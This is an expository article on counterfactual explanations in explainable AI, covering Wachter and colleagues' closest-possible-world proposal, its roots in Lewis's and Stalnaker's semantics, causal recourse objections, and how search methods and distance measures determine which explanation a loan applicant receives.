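# Counterfactual explanations in explainable AI: the closest possible world and its reuse for making training data

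## What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how the facts about a case would have had to differ for a model to give another outcome. In the usual example, a bank's automated system refuses someone a loan, and the bank explains that the applicant earns £30,000 a year and would have got the loan on £45,000. The example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which argued that organisations should give people such statements about automated decisions, favourable or not. The proposal became a starting point for much of the work on counterfactuals in explainable AI, the field that tries to make model outputs understandable to people.

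The general form has two parts: the model returned score p because the variables V had the values (v₁, v₂, …), and if V had instead had the values (v₁′, v₂′, …), the model would have returned score p′. Many sets of values fit the second part. The applicant would presumably also have got the loan on £90,000, but knowing that is not much help. Wachter and colleagues therefore add that an ideal counterfactual changes the values as little as possible and so describes the "closest possible world", an idea they connect with the philosopher David Lewis. They also accept that one refusal can have several good counterfactuals, and the abstract of the 2018 journal version of *Counterfactual explanations without opening the black box* uses the looser phrase "close possible world".

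They wanted such statements to help a person understand a decision, contest it, and learn what would have to change for a better result next time. The loan example can do all three. It ties the refusal to income. If the bank has the wrong figure on file and the applicant really earns £46,000, the applicant has grounds to challenge the decision. If the figure is right, the applicant knows what income to aim for. That target is valid only while the bank keeps the same model, an assumption that Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) make explicit in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*.

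### Features, instances and the decision boundary

A machine-learning model learns its rule from past cases rather than having a programmer write it. Suppose the bank keeps a table of old loans. Each row, called an instance, describes one borrower. One column records the known outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid, and each of the others is a feature, such as income, credit score, education or age. A classifier is a function that takes an instance's feature values and returns one of a fixed set of classes, here "approve" or "refuse". Most classifiers do this by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold.

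The model learns from rows called the training data. Developers hold back other rows as test data, because a model can do well on cases it was trained on and badly on new ones. The query instance is the case whose classification someone wants explained.

Two features can be plotted on a chart, with income on one axis and the sum requested on the other, so that every applicant is a point. Suppose the trained model approves anyone whose income is at least three times the sum requested. The line where income equals three times the sum is the decision boundary, where the prediction switches class. An applicant who earns £30,000 and asks for £15,000 falls on the side where the model refuses. An income of £45,000 would move the point across, and so would a request for £10,000. With many features the boundary is a surface that can't be drawn, and in a complicated model it may bend and fold. The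 method is still to find a point on the other side and list how it differs from the query instance.

### Why not describe the model, or rank its features?

Explaining a machine learning model had mostly meant conveying some of its internal logic, which is hard even for small models. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network (layers of simple connected units) to predict law students' first-year grades from three features. It had 40 internal units and 941 weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Image-recognition networks of the time had more than ten million weights. A list of weights would be useless to a student who wants to understand one prediction.

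A counterfactual avoids the problem because it can be found just by feeding inputs to the model and reading the outputs. The bank doesn't have to publish the model either. However, the applicant learns about only one crossing of the boundary and very little about the rest of it. The statement also doesn't establish anything about causes outside the model. A higher income would have changed the bank's decision, but it might not have made the applicant more likely to repay.

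A more popular alternative gives each feature a weight for its importance to one prediction. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes LIME as sampling points around the query instance and fitting a simple model, such as a linear one, that imitates the original in that neighbourhood. SHAP, also widely used, adds the features one at a time, records how far each moves the score, and averages over the orders in which they could be added. Suppose such a method ranks income and loan amount as the top two reasons for a refusal. As Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) point out in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, the applicant still does not know whether changing one of them would be enough, whether both must change, or whether even changing both would fail.

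They back this up with a small model that anyone can check by hand. It has three yes-or-no features, and its score is

A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃.

The decision is positive when the score is at least 1. For an instance with all three features equal to 1, the score is 22, and SHAP assigns weights of 6, 6 and 10, so A₃ looks most important. But setting A₃ to 0 only lowers the score to 2, so the decision stays positive. Setting only A₁ or only A₂ to 0 gives a score of 11, which is also positive. The decision changes only when both A₁ and A₂ are set to 0, so that pair is the only counterfactual explanation, and it does not include A₃.

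Fernández-Loría and colleagues also apply SHAP to the decision instead of the score. The weights become ½, ½ and 0, which improves the ranking by moving A₃ down. But a different model, whose score is A₁ × A₂, yields the same weights, even though changing either feature is enough to change its decision. The weights therefore don't show whether both features must change or either one is enough, which is most of what someone planning a new application needs to know. Fernández-Loría and colleagues don't fault the ranking methods for this, since they were built to explain predictions, not decisions.

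### What makes one counterfactual better than another

Researchers judge counterfactuals by a list of properties. The names vary a little from paper to paper, but six recur.

| Property | Requirement | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The model gives the other outcome for the altered instance | £45,000 qualifies; £40,000 does not, since the model would still refuse |
| Proximity | The total change is small | £45,000, not £90,000 |
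| Sparsity | Few features change | A higher income alone, not a higher income plus a new job and a new address |
| Plausibility | The altered instance could really occur | Not a 19-year-old with twenty years of employment |
| Actionability | Only features that the person can change do change | A smaller request, not "be ten years younger" |
| Diversity | Several explanations differ from one another | One proposes a higher income, another a smaller loan |

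A counterfactual can be plausible without being actionable. An applicant ten years younger is plausible, and the bank may have lent to dozens of such people, but this applicant cannot become ten years younger. Some methods handle actionability by asking users which features they are willing to change, as in *Fair Recourse for All* (2026).

The ordinary validity requirement covers only one altered instance, in this case the applicant with an income of £45,000 and everything else held fixed. Other applicants on £45,000 may still be refused a loan. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) distinguish this weak validity from strong validity, which requires any instance with the new values to receive a different class from the original. By their analysis, nearly all existing methods belong to a family that meets only the weak requirement.

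Sparsity and proximity have simple measures. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) measures sparsity as the number of features that differ between the original x and the counterfactual x′, and proximity as the sum of the absolute differences, Σ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ|. Lower numbers are better on both, so a sparse explanation has a low sparsity score. Plausibility has no agreed measure. *Fair Recourse for All* uses a neural network's error in reconstructing the counterfactual, on the reasoning that the network will reconstruct unusual instances badly. Another approach estimates how densely real data fill the region around the counterfactual. These two approaches measure different things and may disagree about which counterfactuals are plausible.

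The properties can also conflict. For the applicant who earns £30,000 and asks for £15,000, the nearest approved point by straight-line distance on the chart, in thousands of pounds, is an income of £31,500 with a request for £10,500. It is about 4.7 units away and changes both features. Asking for £10,000 with the same income changes only one feature but is 5 units away, so proximity favours the first option and sparsity favours the second. The conflict disappears if distance is the sum of the separate changes, because the first option then totals 6 and the second 5. Wachter and colleagues chose the summed distance for this reason when they explained a model of diabetes risk, and most of their printed examples change a single measurement. For one woman, for example, a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3 would have given a risk score of 0.51.

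Changing the distance measure does not resolve the conflict between proximity and plausibility. In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) give the example of a house with 2.312 rooms, which is very close to a two-room house but meaningless. They also reproduce a comparison using recordings of electrical activity in the brain (EEG). A real recording from the other class was at a distance of 38.29 from the query instance. An artificial one, generated by the method of Wachter and colleagues, was at a distance of only 3.88, but it contained a spike that put it outside the range of the data. Keane and colleagues doubt that users would find either plausible.

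Some of these conflicts are strictly logical. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always return an explanation, use only values that the query instance lacks, and meet strong validity, which requires those values to guarantee the new outcome for every instance that has them. Suppose a model approves applicants who answer "yes" to exactly one of two questions, and so refuses an applicant who answered "no" to both. Changing either answer would get this applicant approved, but another applicant with the same "yes" might also have answered "yes" to the other question and been refused. Changing both answers would still lead to refusal. No set of new values guarantees approval, so a method that requires the guarantee and uses only new values can't return an explanation for this applicant.

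Other conflicts are a matter of degree, and the evidence for them comes from trials. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, implemented 14 methods and compared them on 18 datasets under one protocol. No method was best on every property. The methods that produced the closest counterfactuals sometimes placed them where real data are sparse, and a different set of methods changed the fewest features. Furman and colleagues conclude that the choice of method should depend on the application. That seems right, but we can't tell from these measures alone which properties matter to the people who receive the explanations.

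### Older work on the same object

Explanations of this kind existed before the name and the legal argument for them. Martens and Provost's 2014 paper *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* studied classifiers that keep advertisements off objectionable web pages. Such a model may use a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words or more, so a list of weights is too long to be a useful explanation. Martens and Provost instead defined an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal changes the page's class, so that removing only some of them is not enough. One page was no longer classified as adult content after six words were removed, including "adult", "enter" and, oddly, "welcome". The last word made sense once they recalled that adult sites often greet visitors with a request to confirm their age.

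Wachter and colleagues recognised this as the closest earlier work in machine learning but thought it applied only to documents, because its search could only delete words and had no obvious extension to quantities such as height. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, who include Provost, call that a misreading. They generalise deleting a word to replacing a feature's value with a reference value, often the average, which gives explanations such as "credit denied because annual income is below average". Their reply shows that the method extends beyond documents, but they grant that a difference of purpose remains, since a manager may be content with "below average" while an applicant who wants the loan may need something more specific.

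*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes inverse classification as determining which values of an instance need adjusting to change its class, and cites work from 2009. In *Generalized Inverse Classification*, by Lash, Lin and colleagues (2016), the instance is a patient with a modelled 55% risk of cardiovascular disease, and the method finds changes that bring the risk below 30%. They divide the features into those nobody can change, such as age, those the patient can change directly, and those that shift as a consequence. Each change takes some effort, and the method looks for the lowest risk within a limit on total effort, whereas Wachter and colleagues fix the outcome and look for the least effort. Verma and colleagues treat the two lines of work as having the same goals.

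The oldest of these precursors, the nearest unlike neighbour, is the closest existing instance that belongs to a different class. For the refused applicant, it is the most similar past applicant who got a loan. Dasarathy (1995), in *Nearest unlike neighbor (NUN)*, used it to estimate how much confidence a classifier's decision deserved, not to explain the decision. According to Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, it was first used in explainable AI only to help find "even if" cases, instances that differ from the query instance but get the same outcome. Cummins and Bridge then showed the neighbour itself to users, as a "nearest miss". By 2020 Keane and Smyth, in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, were using nearest unlike neighbours as counterfactual explanations in their own right and asking how many good ones a dataset contains.

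## Lewis's closest possible world and what machine learning keeps of it

The phrase "closest possible world", which Wachter and colleagues use for their ideal counterfactual, comes from a theory that the American philosopher David Lewis set out in his book *Counterfactuals* (1973). Lewis wanted to know what makes a sentence like "if I had struck this match, it would have lit" true when nobody struck the match. The "if" of elementary logic doesn't explain this, because it makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false. It would also make "if I had struck this match, it would have turned into a fish" true.

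### Lewis's truth condition

A possible world is a way things could have been, down to the last detail, and our own world is one of them. In the sentence "if A had been the case, C would have been the case", A is the antecedent and C is the consequent. Lewis counts the sentence as true if some world where A and C are both true is closer to ours, meaning more similar overall, than any world where A is true and C is false. He also counts it as true by default if there is no possible world where A is true.

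Lewis arranges possible worlds in nested spheres around ours. The innermost sphere contains only our world, since no other world resembles it as much as it resembles itself, and each larger sphere adds worlds that resemble it less. The counterfactual "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if some sphere contains at least one world where A holds, and C holds in every world in that sphere where A does.

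The applicant from the earlier example earns £30,000 and asks for £15,000, at a bank that lends to anyone whose income is at least three times the request. The sentence "If the applicant had earned £45,000, the bank would have lent" is true because the bank lends in the closest worlds where the applicant earns £45,000. The smallest spheres contain no such worlds, since the applicant still earns £30,000 in all of them and only trifles differ, such as the colour of a coat. Further out are worlds with an income of £45,000, the same request and the same lending rule, and in those the bank lends. The bank refuses in worlds where the applicant earns £45,000 and asks for £20,000, but these are further out still because they change the request for no reason.

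A true counterfactual can become false when its antecedent is lengthened. It is true that the bank would have lent if the applicant had earned £45,000, but false that it would have lent if the applicant had earned £45,000 and asked for £20,000. With the "if" of elementary logic, a true conditional stays true however much one adds to its antecedent. Lewis's theory explains the difference, because the longer antecedent first comes true in a larger sphere, where different worlds determine whether the conditional is true. An applicant who is told about the £45,000 and then decides to borrow more as well is therefore relying on a conditional that the explanation did not include.

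### One closest world, several, or none

Robert Stalnaker had published a simpler version five years earlier, in *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968). He first proposed that we decide whether to believe a conditional by adding its antecedent to our beliefs, making whatever adjustments consistency requires, and checking whether the consequent is then true. To define when a conditional is true, he replaced the adjusted beliefs with a possible world. A "selection function" takes an antecedent and a starting world, and returns one world in which the antecedent is true and which otherwise differs minimally from the starting world. The conditional is true if the consequent is true in the returned world. If the antecedent is impossible, the function returns an "absurd world" in which everything is true, including contradictions. Stalnaker's formal conditions narrow down the acceptable selection functions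 without determining a single one, and he treated the choice among them as a practical matter outside the logic.

Because the function returns a single world, it doesn't allow ties. Lewis's example of a tie involves two composers, the French Bizet and the Italian Verdi. If they had been compatriots, both might have been French or both Italian, and nothing obviously favours either world. Lewis therefore counts "they would have been French" and "they would have been Italian" as false, but "they would have been French or Italian" as true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals*, a unique closest world (given that there is a closest world at all) implies conditional excluded middle: for any A and C, either "if A, it would be that C" or "if A, it would be that not C" is true. So for a fair coin that nobody tossed, either "it would have landed heads"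 or "it would have landed tails" has to be true, whereas on Lewis's account both are false.

Lewis also rejected the limit assumption, the claim that there is always at least one closest A-world. Take the antecedent "if I were over seven feet tall". For any world where the speaker is over seven feet tall, there is another where he exceeds seven feet by half as much, which is closer to his actual height, so no world is closest. If a counterfactual is true whenever its consequent holds in all the closest A-worlds, then every consequent is true by default here, however absurd, because there are no closest worlds in which it could fail. Lewis's condition avoids this because it requires only a small enough sphere, not a smallest one.

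Both puzzles have counterparts in machine learning. If the bank lends only to people who earn *more* than three times the request, there is no nearest successful applicant, since an income of £45,000.50 is closer than £45,001, and so on. This does little harm, because incomes come in pennies and programs stop at some tolerance. Ties matter more. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) treats data points as worlds and measures distance by counting the features on which two points differ. Its small example has three yes-or-no features, and the model's answer is positive when the first two are both "yes" or when the third is. This could describe a bank that lends to anyone who has a steady job and savings, or who has a guarantor. An applicant with a job but no savings or guarantor could then be approved by gaining either one, and the two changes are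 equally small.

A program that reports just one of these points behaves like Stalnaker's selection function. Ignatiev and colleagues construct explanations on Lewis's pattern, which have to cover all the nearest points. For the loan, such an explanation would say that the bank would have lent if the applicant had had savings or a guarantor. Listing every nearest point takes a lot of computation, and it may be infeasible when a feature can take infinitely many values. They therefore also define a narrower kind of explanation, which gives the new values and the old values that have to stay the same. In the loan example, savings are enough as long as the applicant keeps the job, and a guarantor is enough whatever else changes.

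The proviso about the job shows that a counterfactual can be true in Lewis's sense without being a guarantee. "If this applicant had had savings, the bank would have lent" is true because the applicant still has the job in the closest world with savings. It remains true even though the bank would refuse an unemployed person with savings. Lewis's condition is therefore weaker than Amgoud and Cooper's strong validity, which requires the new outcome for every instance with the new values.

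### Fine's objection and the ranking of similarities

Lewis's 1973 book relied largely on ordinary judgements of overall similarity to decide which worlds are closer to ours. In a 1975 review in the journal *Mind*, the philosopher Kit Fine described a case where those judgements lead to the wrong answer. If the launch system was in working order, the sentence "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" is plainly true. But a world after a nuclear war is very different from ours, while a world in which Nixon presses the button, a wire fails and life goes on as before is very similar. If overall similarity decides which world is closer, it is the one where the wire fails, and the sentence is false.

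Lewis replied in "Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow" (1979). He kept the truth condition and gave up the idea that an offhand impression of similarity is the right guide to closeness. Some kinds of similarity count for more than others, and he ranked them:

1. It matters most to avoid large, widespread and varied violations of the laws of our world.
2. Next, the region of space and time in which particular facts match ours *perfectly* should be as large as possible.
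3. After that, even small and local violations of law should be few.
4. Approximate similarity of particular facts counts for little or nothing, even where people care about those facts a great deal.

A "miracle" in Lewis's sense is an event that breaks the laws of our world, though not necessarily the laws of the world where it happens. Suppose our laws are deterministic, so that the complete state of the world at one time fixes its state at every other time. There are then four kinds of candidates for the closest world.

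| What happens | Violations of our laws | Match with our world | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses, the missiles fly | One small miracle | Perfect until just before he presses | Closest |
| He presses without any break in the laws | None | Imperfect at every time, because a different present needs a different past all the way back | Loses on rank 2 |
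| He presses, the signal dies in the wire, life goes on | Two small miracles | Perfect until just before he presses, approximate afterwards (he remembers pressing, and his fingerprint is on the button) | Loses on rank 3 |
| He presses, the signal dies and every trace of the event vanishes | A large and varied miracle | Perfect before and after | Loses on rank 1 |

The holocaust world ranks as closer than the quiet world, so Fine's sentence comes out true. The quiet world's second miracle produces only an approximate match, which carries almost no weight in the ranking.

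Lewis wanted the same ranking to explain why later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. Pruss (2003), in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*, gives the example of a glass that would hit the ground in a moment if I were to drop it now. "Backtracking" counterfactuals, which go from a changed event to how things would have been earlier, are usually false on Lewis's account. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that the ranking fails to explain this asymmetry for many ordinary processes that don't run in reverse, such as frying an egg. If we trace the laws backwards in time from the fried egg, a tiny change to the molecules is enough to stop the egg from ever "unfrying" into its shell. So with one small miracle, there is a world in which nobody cracked the egg but which matches ours perfectly from the moment of that change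 onward. The ranking gives no reason to prefer a world that shares our past to this one, which shares our future.

Machine learning did not inherit an agreed measure of closeness from philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers developed similarity analyses mainly to study the logic of counterfactuals, and attempts to extend them to the truth of particular sentences attracted intense criticism. Lewis's logic of spheres is much better established than any method for deciding which worlds belong in which sphere, but a program needs such a method to calculate closeness as a number.

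### From worlds to rows of data

*Adequate and fair explanations (2020)* treats the instances in the feature space as the "worlds" of Lewis's semantics and notes that someone still has to specify a norm, a rule for measuring distances between them. The distance function takes the place of similarity between worlds, and the trained model takes the place of the laws of nature, since its weights stay fixed while the inputs vary.

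The philosopher Freiesleben defends the link in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020). He traces it from Lewis and Stalnaker to Wachter and colleagues, and describes an explanation put into words as a true counterfactual conditional. Its antecedent reports a change in the input features, and its consequent reports the matching change in the classification. This description seems right, if incomplete. "If your income had been £45,000, you would have got the loan" is the kind of sentence Lewis analysed, and it is true on his theory.

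Lewis starts with an antecedent and uses closeness to determine what would have followed, whereas the explanation method starts with the desired outcome and searches for an antecedent that leads to it. Once the search has settled on a full set of feature values, the model computes the outcome, so no theory of similarity is needed to determine it. Many conditionals can be true of the same model, including "if your income had been £90,000, you would have got the loan". The method uses closeness to choose which of them to report, while Lewis uses it to determine which conditionals are true.

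Temraz and Keane, whose 2021 paper reuses counterfactuals as training data, summarise Lewis as holding that a counterfactual is the closest world with a different outcome. This misreports Lewis, though it accurately describes the nearest unlike neighbour. A counterfactual in his theory is a sentence, not a world, and its consequent need not differ from what actually happened. For example, "Even if the applicant had earned £31,000, the bank would have refused" is a true counterfactual. The error does not affect their method, which needs pairs of similar instances from different classes, and Lewis's theory has no bearing on whether copying such pairs improves a model.

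*Beyond But-for Test (2026)* discusses a similar definition by Alfano and colleagues for abstract argumentation, which studies networks of arguments that attack one another. A labelling records the status of every argument, such as accepted or rejected, and each permissible labelling serves as a possible world. A counterfactual is a labelling that gives the argument in question a different status, when no other such labelling is closer to the original. The paper also describes networks that permit only one labelling. The definition can't provide an explanation for these because they have no alternative worlds, so the paper uses interventions on the network instead.

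We could also take the outcome as the antecedent and ask what would have been different if the bank had approved the loan. This is a backtracking question, because the decision comes after the income, and Lewis's ranking gives it an odd answer. The closest world in which the bank approves the loan shares our past until just before the decision. Then a small miracle occurs, perhaps a fault in the bank's computer, and the applicant gets the loan on £30,000. No explanation method returns that answer, because they all hold the model fixed. The model is thus a stricter law than any in Lewis's worlds, where antecedents normally come true through small violations of law.

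Distance functions also depart from Lewis's 1979 ranking in how they treat approximate similarity. Lewis gives it little or no weight, but the usual distance function measures little else, so it ranks an income £1,000 away from the real one as closer than an income £15,000 away. This kind of closeness resembles the everyday notion that Fine attacked more than the one Lewis replaced it with. Freiesleben records that Lewis himself regarded the under-specified notion of similarity as the weak spot of his framework. A formula removes the vagueness, which helps anyone who has to write a program, but the choice of formula still needs a defence that Lewis's account can't provide.

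### What a row leaves out

Unlike one of Lewis's possible worlds, a row of data is incomplete. Some rows don't match any possible world, such as one describing a house with 2.312 rooms. Wachter and colleagues warn that it is at least as important for the solution to come from a "possible world" as it is for it to be close.

Other rows can describe more than one possible world. Freiesleben imagines an online loan form that asks how many pets the applicant has, and an applicant who gets approved by claiming two more than she owns. In the bank's table, a row with two extra pets could record a world where she has bought two cats or one where she has lied. The model can't distinguish these worlds because its only input is the row. For Lewis they are different worlds at different distances from ours, and an explanation that mentions the pets is ambiguous between them.

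Lewis insisted that no possible world differs from ours in only one fact. If Caesar had not crossed the Rubicon, his ambitions, the orders in his camp and the sound of splashing oars could not all have stayed the same. The closest possible world therefore differs from ours no more than it must. In Lewis's 1979 account, it departs from ours through a small miracle shortly before the antecedent comes true, and the laws of nature hold from then on. For example, if an applicant had, a year ago, started to earn £45,000, they would have paid more tax since then and would probably have saved more.

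A counterfactual explanation that changes only a person's income holds their savings fixed. In Lewis's terms, keeping the savings exactly the same despite the different income would take further miracles, meaning violations of natural law. On this point, his account supports the critics who want causal models, even though papers on counterfactual explanations cite him.

### Surgery on a causal model

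Wachter and colleagues say that a closest possible world is implicit in their definition, but that their changes to variables are more like Judea Pearl's "mini-surgeries" than Lewis's "miracles". They came to counterfactuals through the theory of knowledge, where some philosophers require knowledge to be sensitive, meaning that if p were false, the person would not believe p. They adapt the formula so that if some other fact q were false, the person would not believe p, and they count q as an explanation of the belief. Here the model takes the person's place, so the formula explains why the model holds its "belief" about the applicant. Facts about the applicant's life enter the explanation only if that belief depends on them.

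Pearl, a computer scientist, works with structural causal models, which have one equation for each variable. The equation gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and unmeasured background factors. Suppose people save one fifth of their annual income plus a personal amount that varies between people. An applicant earns £30,000 and has savings of £8,000, so the personal amount must be £2,000. To find out what would have happened on £45,000, Pearl replaces the equation for income with £45,000, keeps the personal amount the same, and solves the remaining equations. Savings come to £11,000. Setting savings to £11,000 in the same way leaves income at £30,000, because savings don't cause income in this model.

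Surgery and miracle both bring about the antecedent without rewriting its causes, then let the consequences follow. They differ in what the theorist has to supply. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals (2025)* contrasts Lewis's abstract relation of comparative similarity between undivided worlds with the structural equations used by Joseph Halpern and Pearl. The paper gives states an internal structure so that it can define a "small miracle" precisely. It remains open which of the two accounts is more basic. Freiesleben cites the philosophers Woodward and Hitchcock for the view that a structural equation can be read as a set of primitive counterfactuals.

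Overwriting one cell in a row of data is a surgery in Pearl's sense, on a simple causal model in which every feature has an arrow to the decision and no feature has an arrow to any other. This model is exact for the computer program, because someone can type a new income into the bank's system without changing the savings field, and the output will change just as the explanation predicts. But the model is false for most people's lives, where changing one feature also changes others.

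### Does advice need a causal model?

In *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera objected that people who have been turned down want to know what to do, and can't learn this from a nearby point on the other side of the decision boundary. Acting to change one feature may also change others, so a person who makes the change in the explanation may end up at a different point from the one it describes.

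Advice based on a counterfactual explanation can fail even when the explanation is correct. Suppose a bank calculates a score by adding income in thousands of pounds to twice the number of years in the present job, and lends to anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in the job for five years scores 40. The bank correctly explains that the applicant would have scored 50 with an income of £40,000 and everything else the same. The applicant then finds a new job that pays £40,000, but the years in the present job drop to zero, so the score is still 40 and the bank refuses again.

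The recommended change can also be larger than necessary. Another bank might add income to twice the applicant's savings, both in thousands of pounds, and again lend at a score of 50. Someone with an income of £30,000 and savings of £5,000 scores 40 and would need an income of £40,000 if their savings stayed the same. But if they save half of any extra income, raising their income to £35,000 also raises their savings to £7,500, which brings the score to 50. Karimi and his co-authors therefore replace the search for the nearest point with a search for the least demanding set of actions that, according to the causal model, would produce the outcome the person wants.

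Wachter and colleagues had anticipated the complaint in 2017. They grant that their method naively treats the variables as independent, but argue that this is sensible when people use a counterfactual to check their data for mistakes, since mistakes in different fields can be treated as independent. They also argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and hard to explain to lay people. They add that a causal model of dependencies such as those between a woman's age, body mass index and number of pregnancies "may ultimately be irrelevant", though it could help experts, such as doctors choosing an intervention to move a patient out of a risk group.

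That concession also applies to one of the three purposes that Wachter and colleagues set for their explanations, helping people to obtain a better result next time. An applicant who is deciding between a new job and a smaller loan is in the same position as the doctor. Their defence holds for the other two purposes. Correcting a wrong income in the bank's records changes only that entry, so a causal model would not improve the explanation. Nor would it improve the explanation for a person who only wants to understand how the decision depended on the recorded facts.

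Causal models are also hard to build, as Karimi's own work shows. In a second 2020 paper, he and a slightly different group of coauthors proved that nobody can guarantee successful advice without knowing the true structural equations. Since these equations are rarely known, they looked for actions that would succeed with high probability.

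## Finding a counterfactual by search

Wachter and colleagues find counterfactuals with the same tools that train the model. In training, the data stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the weights until the model's outputs match the known outcomes. In their search, the weights stay fixed while the optimiser adjusts the instance until the output matches the desired one. The search solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

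Here x is the query instance, x′ is the candidate counterfactual, f(x′) is the model's score for the candidate, and y′ is the desired score. The squared term measures how far the candidate's score is from the desired one, and d(x, x′) measures how far the candidate is from the query instance. The two conflict because the only candidate at distance zero is the query instance, which has the wrong score. λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to the distance.

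The program works in a loop. It finds the best candidate for a small λ, raises λ, and searches again until the score is close enough to y′. Suppose a bank computes a score of

0.05 × income − 0.1 × debt − 1.25,

with both amounts in thousands of pounds, and refuses anyone who scores below 0. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 5 scores −0.25. An income of 35 would bring the score to 0, and so would a debt of 2.5. Let only income vary for now, and count £10,000 of income as one unit of distance. While λ is 4 or less, the best candidate is the unchanged applicant, because any rise in income costs more than it gains. At λ = 10 the best candidate earns £33,000, at λ = 100 it earns £34,800, and at λ = 1,000 it earns £34,980. The answers approach £35,000 without reaching it, so an applicant who took the last one literally would be refused again. A careful programmer sets the target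 slightly past the boundary, or runs the final answer through the model before showing it to anyone.

Some later papers apply λ to the distance term instead, including *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2020) and *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021). Both still describe raising λ, but in this form a larger λ keeps the candidate closer to the query instance, so λ has to be lowered.

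Wachter and colleagues report that any optimiser able to train the model works about equally well for the search. These optimisers follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input improves the objective fastest. Following the gradient is efficient for neural networks but useless for a decision tree, whose output stays flat and then jumps. The search can also settle in a local minimum, a point that is better than those around it but worse than another further away. They therefore start the search from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

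### The distance decides the explanation

As a first choice for d, Wachter and colleagues suggest Manhattan distance, the sum of the separate changes, with each change divided by the median absolute deviation (MAD) of its feature:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

The MAD of a feature is the median distance of its values from their median. For incomes of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 100, the median is 30, the distances from it are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 70, and the MAD is 10. The standard deviation is about 29, mostly because of the one income of 100. Wachter and colleagues prefer the MAD because such outliers affect it less.

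Now let the applicant's income and debt both vary, and suppose the MAD is 10 for income and 2 for debt. Each row of the table gives the nearest point on the boundary under a different distance measure.

| Distance | Nearest point | How far |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, unscaled | Debt falls to £2,500 | 2.5 (the income change would be 5) |
| Manhattan, divided by MAD | Income rises to £35,000 | 0.5 (the debt change would be 1.25) |
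| Euclidean (straight-line), unscaled | Income £31,000 and debt £3,000 | 2.24 |
| Euclidean, divided by MAD | Income £34,310 and debt £4,655 | 0.46 |

All four points are on the boundary of the same model, and nothing in the model makes one better than the others. Whoever chooses the distance therefore chooses the explanation, including whether the applicant is told to earn more or to pay back a loan. Dividing by the MAD makes a change count as smaller if people differ a lot on that feature. This is at best a rough measure of how hard the change is to make, since incomes may vary widely across a population while each person finds their own hard to raise. Wachter and colleagues say that the choice of distance should be refined for each subject and task.

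### The law-school test

Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance measure matters, using the small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam (LSAT) scores. The data record race as 0 for white and 1 for black. For each of five students, they looked for the nearest instance for which the network predicted an average grade.

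In the 2017 version of the paper, plain Euclidean distance gave race values such as −0.65 and 2.02. The 2018 journal version reports different values for the test, from −1.0 to 0.9, but they don't describe anybody either. This happens because one unit of race is the whole difference between the two groups, while one unit of the LSAT is a single point on a scale of dozens. Unscaled distance treats these as equal changes, so changing race can move the prediction while adding little distance.

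Rescaling the features with Manhattan distance divided by the MAD reduced the problem, but race still came out at impossible values such as 0.1 and 0.2. These values disappeared only when Wachter and colleagues also clamped race, which means running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, then keeping the nearer result.

With both corrections, the three white students' counterfactuals changed only the exam score. The first student, for example, had an LSAT score of 39 and an above-average prediction, and a score of 34 would have made the prediction average. The two black students' counterfactuals changed both the exam score and their race, to white. This is evidence that the network's predictions for those two depend on race. As Wachter and colleagues point out, the white students' results don't show that race was irrelevant to their predictions, because a counterfactual describes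 only one way to change a prediction.

### Several answers at once

Random restarts may produce several different counterfactuals or the same one many times over. DiCE, the method of Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, searches for a whole set together and rewards the set for being varied. For k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ it minimises

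average loss + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × diversity.

Diversity is the determinant of a matrix whose entry for each pair of counterfactuals is 1/(1 + the distance between them). For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, this equals 1 − 1/(1 + D)². Identical counterfactuals score 0, a pair one unit apart scores 0.75, and no pair reaches 1. Rewarding diversity this way therefore strongly discourages duplicates but gives little incentive to move two already different counterfactuals further apart.

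Mothilal and colleagues also replace the squared loss with a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the candidate is safely across the boundary, at a probability of about 0.73. A squared loss with a target probability of 1 keeps pushing the candidate after it has crossed, so the changes become larger than the person needs. For categorical features such as occupation, they count any change as a distance of 1. Users can set limits, such as a maximum income of $200,000, or choose which features may vary. After the search, a clean-up step takes the numerical features that changed only slightly and restores their original values one at a time, as long as the outcome holds.

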